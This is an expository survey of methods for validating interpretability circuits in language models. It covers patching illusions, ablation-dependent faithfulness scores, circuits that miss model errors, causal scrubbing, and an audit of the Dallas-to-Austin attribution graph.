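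Suppose the input is 1, which gives hidden values of 1, 0 and 1. A researcher patches the direction that combines the first two units equally, using its value from a run with an input of 5. Both units rise by 2, so the hidden values become 3, 2 and 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch carries information about the input from the first unit, which does not affect the output, and changes the output through the second unit, which is zero on every normal run.

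Makelov and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who receives an object. They trained a single direction to carry information about which name comes first, using a method that searches for directions that change the output as desired when patched. They did this in the hidden activations of an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant, and in the residual stream. The table gives the average percentage by which patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

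| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All of the activity | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "later weights" means the weights that the three main name-copying heads use to compute where to attend. The residual-stream results barely change between versions of the patch. In the MLP, however, most of the effect disappears without the ignored part, and replacing all of the activity slightly strengthens the correct answer. Such directions are probably common, because this MLP turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect on the output. The researchers found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

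Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard the effect as a fact about how networks represent information. Variation in a network's inputs normally spreads into directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation can include such directions too. They support this with the copying network, where they take the third unit, which carries the signal, and remove the part that the output ignores. Patching what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject the correct direction.

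This counterexample depends on how the direction is scaled. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu's team patches the shortened version. If it is restored to length 1, as Makelov's team did, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes, although Wu's team expected this to make the result worse. But the misleading direction also passes, because the two directions become identical once the ignored part is removed and the lengths are equal. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one, so neither version of the test identifies the genuine direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, since rotating the hidden units would swap the roles of the two directions.

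Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's prediction in only 4.2% of cases, and a percentage reduction in preference can look large when the probabilities barely change. If the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference is halved but the answer stays the same. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov's team trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction might not work for any other pair. Makelov and colleagues anticipated the objection about the naming task. They argue that several components usually share a signal, and that three components with effects this large would reverse the answer.

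The criticisms show that the MLP direction has a limited effect, but they don't explain the contrast with the residual stream, where the same training method and measure gave consistent results. The −8% is the most important figure for a claim about what the model does on its own. It doesn't depend on dividing a direction into parts, and it shows that this MLP's normal activity doesn't help carry the information in the way the patch suggests. The MLP could still contain two real routes that cancel, as P's do. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain such exact pairs.

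Transcoder features avoid part of the problem because their decoder vectors write to the MLP's output instead of its hidden activity, so the 2,304 ignored dimensions aren't involved. Strong steering can still activate unused pathways later in the model. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that several common interventions move activity away from its natural distribution, including replacing it with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. They mention experiments that multiply features by up to 15.

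Interventions that use natural values can still put a model in an unnatural state. Suppose a model's activity always lies within a distance of 1 from some centre. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the computation under study, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't detect. The same departure can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another. If it leaves the next layer's output unchanged, a claim about that output is safe, but a claim about the contributions of the layer's individual weights may not be.

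Holding the intermediate features fixed helps detect unused routes. If steering A raises X through a route that bypasses B, the effect will remain when B stays at its original value. The test can't detect an unused route that begins after B, because holding B fixed blocks that route too. To look for one, a researcher can compare the later features that respond to the intervention with those active on natural prompts where A is weaker or stronger. If the effect depends on features that never respond on such prompts, the intervention has probably created the path.

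## Checks to require before accepting a circuit

Researchers need to hold intermediate features fixed and look for unused routes if they claim that a feature affects an answer through a named path, but not if they claim only that it contributes to the answer. If they claim to explain a behaviour, they also need to test the circuit as a whole. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features in a similar way, on six levels. At the lowest level, a model's activity contains some information about the feature. At the fifth, intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. At the highest, the explanation also predicts the results of changes that weren't used to build it.

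### What each claim requires

| Claim | Minimum test | Result that refutes it | What to fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A makes a specific contribution to the answer on this prompt | Remove A in the original model with attention free, and compare the effect with that of at least 19 matched controls | A's effect is no larger than the controls', and nothing is compensating for A's removal | A's features, the size of the change, the layer range, the logit to measure, the controls |
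| A acts on the answer through B | A mediation test with all four runs | Holding B fixed leaves A's effect unchanged, and changing B alone does not affect the answer | B's features, the layer range, the share of A's effect that should pass through B |
| This circuit explains the behaviour on these prompts | Run the circuit with everything else replaced, on prompts not used to find it, then remove each listed part in turn | The circuit's answers differ from the model's more often than an agreed limit, or random circuits of the same size do as well | The circuit, the prompts, the replacement method, the measure, the limit |

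A claim lower in the table also needs the tests above it. A set of features could reproduce a model's answers without being connected the way the diagram shows.

Fixing the details beforehand matters most when the result is intermediate. Suppose holding B constant removes 30% of A's effect. A researcher who had not said how much of the effect should pass through B could report this as support for the path or as evidence of a direct route. Munigety avoided this problem by listing three possible outcomes before he removed any features: the features might be necessary, contribute without being necessary, or have no effect. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) also chose their feature labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of interventions.

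### Sufficiency and minimality

A circuit is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when everything outside it carries no information about the prompt. To test this, researchers keep the circuit's parts running, replace the activity of everything else, and compare the output with the full model's.

This test can miss an omitted feature, as the three-feature example shows. Suppose a proposed circuit contains Q and R but not P. Setting P to zero leaves L at 6, so the circuit's output matches the model's exactly, even though P inhibits R and raises L. The omission shows only in R, whose activation is 6 in the circuit and 4 in the model. Researchers should therefore compare the intermediate features as well as the output.

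Researchers also have to state which components they left in place. The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small names the person who receives an object. The usual test of this circuit replaces attention heads outside it but keeps every MLP, so a good score is no evidence about which MLPs matter. Error nodes in an attribution graph raise the same problem. If they keep their original values, they may supply much of the answer, so it is best to report the result both with the original errors and with the errors replaced.

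A circuit should be minimal, meaning that it contains no unnecessary parts. Otherwise, a researcher could pass the sufficiency test by listing the whole model. The simplest check is to remove each part in turn and see whether L changes. But this check would discard P, because removing P from the circuit of P, Q and R leaves L unchanged. Dropping P is harmless for reproducing L on this prompt, but not for explaining how the model computes it. A mediation test is enough to show that P has a role.

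Claudia Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such requirements into statistical tests. Their tests cover three properties:

- *Preservation:* the circuit behaves as the full model does.
- *Localisation:* the behaviour depends on the circuit, so removing the circuit removes the behaviour.
- *Minimality:* the circuit has no redundant connections.

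Among the circuits tested from earlier research, one for completing the documentation of Python functions passed the minimality test, but others contained unnecessary connections. Removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits had little effect on how well those circuits approximated the model.

### The score depends on the replacement

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness score depends greatly on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. For instance, suppose the proposed circuit in the three-feature example contains P and R but not Q. The circuit reproduces a third of the logit if researchers set Q to zero, but all of it if they replace Q with an average equal to Q's value on this prompt.

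Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, provide figures for four circuits on the GPT-2 small naming task. Earlier researchers found one of these circuits by hand, and automated methods produced the other three. The score compares average margins, where the margin is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name:

faithfulness = (circuit's margin − empty circuit's margin) / (model's margin − empty circuit's margin)

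A score of 1 means the circuit prefers the correct name as strongly as the model does, and a score above 1 means the circuit's preference is stronger.

| Circuit | Replaced with averages | Replaced with values from another prompt | Replaced with the best constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand (26 heads) | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC (402 connections) | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG (6,498 connections) | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
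| Edge Pruning (256 to 268 connections) | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The Edge Pruning circuits have faithfulness scores furthest from 1 when the replacements are averages and closest to 1 when they come from another prompt, partly because Zhang's team chose the size of these circuits by their score with replacements from another prompt. Dhawan found the same problem in the fruit-fly network, where a score built for one replacement predicted another poorly. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the report names the replacement, and a circuit that scores well under several replacements has better support than one that scores well only under the replacement used to find it.

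### Prompts that played no part in finding the circuit

A claim about a set of prompts needs tests on prompts other than the one that produced the graph. The new prompts should vary both the wording and the content, because a circuit can hold under one change and fail under the other.

Munigety's experiments on the naming task show that conclusions about a circuit can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. He found his name features using 16 names. When he tried eight new ones, the model still answered every prompt correctly, but none of his ten most selective features was the main feature for any new name. The main features were three others, including one that responded to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. A test on only the original 16 names would have supported the claim that the model uses a separate feature for each name, which does not hold for the new names.

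The attention heads were more stable than the features when the wording changed. Restoring the output of the most important head recovered 102% of the difference between two prompts in the original wording and 96% in a new wording. So a claim about which heads produce the behavior can hold over a wider range of prompts than a claim about which features they use.

### Prompts that the model gets wrong

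Researchers usually choose prompts that a model answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues separated the prompts the model got right from those it got wrong, then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model. The table shows their results on the naming task when they used averages as replacements.

| Circuit | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
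|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

When GPT-2 small chooses the wrong one of the two names, a circuit that doesn't repeat the error gives the correct answer. The circuit found by hand does this on about 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. These disagreements barely affect an overall agreement score, because the model was wrong on only 884 of 100,000 prompts. From these figures, the circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts.

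Most of the model's errors that the circuit failed to reproduce came from attention heads outside it. Zhang's team added heads at 63 combinations of head and position, then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts. It reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4%, with the same drop in agreement on correct answers.

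They also traced how some of the errors arise. The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original one had missed. They changed the information that the added heads took from the word for the object, as if the sentence had mentioned a snack instead of, say, a bone. This restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Certain heads in the original circuit normally steer the model away from the repeated name. When they held the outputs of these heads fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. The object should be irrelevant to the answer, but it often affects the answer through heads that were already in the published circuit.

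Circuits do not always reproduce a model's correct answers more often than its errors. On the Python documentation task, one automatically found circuit reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers. In other cases, the circuits had trouble with close decisions, which are more common among errors. For example, a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B for multiple-choice science questions agreed with 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors, but with 46.7% of the correct answers whose margins were as small as those of the errors. On the naming task, however, the circuit still reproduced correct answers more often than errors when their margins were similar.

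These circuits consist of attention heads and connections between model components, not transcoder features, so the percentages do not carry over to attribution graphs. But the same check applies. A circuit said to explain how a model names the recipient should also explain the cases where the model names the wrong person. Otherwise, the claim should be limited to how the model gets the answer right.

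### Validation in weight-sparse models

Some of the most thorough checks so far come from models designed to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 was nonzero. They then looked for circuits for 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code.

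One study treated each node of a circuit as a single neuron or a single channel through which a part of the model reads or writes. To test sufficiency, the researchers froze every node outside the circuit at its average over the training text and kept the smallest circuit that still performed the task to a set standard. To test necessity, they removed only the circuit's nodes from the full model, which severely damaged performance. For three tasks, they also worked out what each node does and checked their descriptions by changing the nodes' activity.

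The circuit for closing brackets gave predictions to test on new inputs. The model has to close a simple list with one bracket and a list inside another list with two. If the circuit is right, the model chooses by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Over ten tokens, the average is 0.1 for a simple list and 0.2 for a nested one. Over 100 tokens, the average for a nested list is only 0.02, so the model should mistake it for a simple list.

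Gao's team found that long nested lists misled the full model as well as the isolated circuit. Similarly capable models with ordinary weights made the same mistake. The researchers could also make the sparse model close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. These tests are stronger than reproducing the original answers because they check predictions about errors that the researchers did not use to find the circuit.

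Even this evidence has gaps. The researchers rescaled the output after isolating each circuit, and are unsure whether this is principled. In the bracket circuit, they also removed some redundant parts by hand and strengthened others to compensate. Their circuits do not fully meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests what each part of a circuit represents as well as which parts matter. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a hypothesis implies which activations researchers can exchange without affecting the behaviour, and the method makes as many of these exchanges as possible at once.

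Take the claim that a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two steps. Suppose it states that the "Texas" features represent only the state, that the "say a capital" features represent only the request for a capital, and that everything else is irrelevant. A scrubbing test could work as follows:

1. Collect many prompts that ask for capitals and other facts about the states containing different cities.
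2. For the "Texas" features, choose a random prompt about a city in the same state, such as Houston, and use the activations from that prompt.
3. For the "say a capital" features, do the same with a random prompt that asks for a capital, such as one about Oakland.
4. Treat the inputs to these features in the same way, working back towards the start of the model. Wherever the claim calls an input irrelevant, take its activity from any prompt in the collection.
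5. Calculate the output, repeat with other prompts and random choices, and compare the average performance with the original model's.

If the claim is right, the model should still answer "Austin" on the Dallas prompt, but its performance will fall if the "Texas" features also carry information specific to Dallas that the model needs. The claim also implies that if "Texas" has an activation of 4 for Dallas and 3 for Houston, the difference has no effect on the answer.

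Redwood Research prefers to replace a component's activity with values from random prompts, rather than zeros or averages, because this keeps the activity's normal variation while breaking its connection to the current prompt. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that this is usually a harder test than using averages. But the test is easy if the two prompts are too similar. In one of Gao's tasks, both prompts in each pair use the same variable name. Exchanging activity within a pair leaves the name intact, so the test can't detect that the circuit is missing the part that copies it.

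The method exposed gaps in explanations that had looked complete. Redwood Research applied it to induction, in which a model predicts "B" after "A" because "A B" appeared earlier in the text. The standard account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of the model's performance. After the researchers revised the account to include comparisons of three consecutive tokens instead of one, along with other routes for information, it recovered 86%.

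A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation. In a model that checks whether brackets balance, two additions to a basic claim recovered 88% and 84% of performance when tested separately, but 72% when combined. More detailed claims allow more activations to be exchanged, so they have more chances to fail. A claim that every detail of every activation matters allows no exchanges, so it scores 100% without explaining anything.

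Causal scrubbing can also accept a wrong claim. If two properties always occur together in the prompts, the test can't show which one a feature represents. Omitting an inhibitory component can even improve the score by making the rest of the circuit look more effective than it is. The original method is also difficult to apply to features that represent continuous quantities, because it allows an exchange only when two prompts have exactly the same value for a property.

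### How strict the tests should be

Many researchers use attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses. In an overview of circuit research published on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that graphs offer hypotheses about circuits, which interventions can then validate and refine. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey's team compares its method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible. On this view, coarse checks are enough for exploration. If an intervention has roughly the predicted effect, the hypothesis is worth pursuing, and a false lead wastes only a few experiments.

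Strict tests at this stage could also lead researchers to abandon useful partial explanations. One commenter on *Causal Scrubbing* welcomed the method but worried that its standard is too strict for a real circuit to meet. The induction results somewhat support this concern, since the account that recovered 35% was the starting point for the one that recovered 86%.

Gao and colleagues, by contrast, write that drawing safety guarantees from interpretability requires a procedure for checking that the explanation is faithful. A partial circuit is especially risky here because the omitted part may produce the behaviour that the guarantee is supposed to exclude. For example, the hand-found circuit for the naming task matched almost every correct answer but omitted heads responsible for most of the errors.

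Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote *Causal Scrubbing*, later came to doubt both kinds of validation. He thinks that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy, and that interpretability research is unlikely to do so. He thinks researchers should judge methods that use a model's internals by whether they help with a practical task, not by how faithful their explanations are. He also found the scrubbing scores hard to interpret, because it was unclear whether an explanation that recovers half of a model's performance is mostly right or basically wrong.

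The arguments for coarse and strict checks are compatible as long as nobody cites an exploratory finding as an established explanation or uses it as a reason to trust a model. For exploration, one intervention with a predicted direction and a matched control is a reasonable minimum. For assurance, a circuit needs all the tests in the table, including tests on prompts the model gets wrong, and causal scrubbing if the argument depends on what the circuit's parts represent. Attribution graphs are not yet close to this standard. Each graph describes a single prompt, and even circuits in small models built for interpretability do not fully pass causal scrubbing.

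Success in a practical task is useful evidence for a circuit but doesn't replace these tests. If a circuit helps researchers find inputs that make a model fail, as the bracket circuit did, the part of the explanation they used must be roughly right, but there may be other ways to make the model fail.

### Auditing the path from Dallas to Austin

The two-step path from Dallas through Texas to Austin is one of the best-known findings from attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku reasons in two steps on this prompt but also uses a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features excite "Texas" features, which excite features for saying "Austin". The word "capital" excites "say a capital" features, which also promote "Austin".

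The researchers tested the graph by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its original activation. They measured the other groups and the model's answer.

- Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
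- Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

The California features swapped in to make the model answer "Sacramento" came from the graph for the same question about Oakland. Swapping in features for other places also changed the answer, but those features needed stronger activation when the place was not a US state.

| Part of the claim | Evidence from the interventions | Verdict |
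|---|---|---|
| "Texas" matters to the answer | Replacing it with California changes the answer to Sacramento | Supported |
| "Dallas" acts on "Texas" | Inhibiting "Dallas" weakens "Texas" | Weakly supported |
| "Dallas" affects the answer through "Texas" | Both steps have the expected effect, but no run inhibits "Dallas" while holding "Texas" fixed | Partly supported |
| The "Texas" features represent the state | The California features produce California's capital | Supported |
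| The listed features account for the answer | None | Not tested |

The link from "Dallas" to "Texas" is only weakly supported because constrained patching can guarantee a direct effect like this one. Lindsey's team acknowledges this problem and treats changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

The swap is stronger evidence because it produced the particular new answer expected from the circuit. It also changed the intermediate step while leaving the "Dallas" features in place, so the new state's features were strong enough to override the shortcut. But the researchers set the activations themselves, so the result doesn't show how much of the original answer came through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut.

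A mediation test could measure how much of the effect of "Dallas" on the logit of "Austin" bypasses the "Texas" group. The test would inhibit "Dallas" while holding the whole "Texas" group fixed, and measure how far the logit still falls.

The published tests also lack matched control features, although the two branches partly serve as controls for each other, as the two kinds of route did in the addition study. Birardi and Paulo later used matched controls for similar swaps in Gemma-2-2B, and the concept-labelled groups redirected the answer far more often than the controls did. A graph for a similar prompt in that model also contains both the "Texas" step and the shortcut.

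The interventions therefore justify the claim that "Texas" features represent the state and contribute to the answer "Austin" on this prompt. They make the two-step path likely but don't measure how much of the effect goes through it. They also don't justify the claim that the circuit explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers such questions in general, and Lindsey and colleagues don't make that claim. They call their case studies existence proofs and say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.
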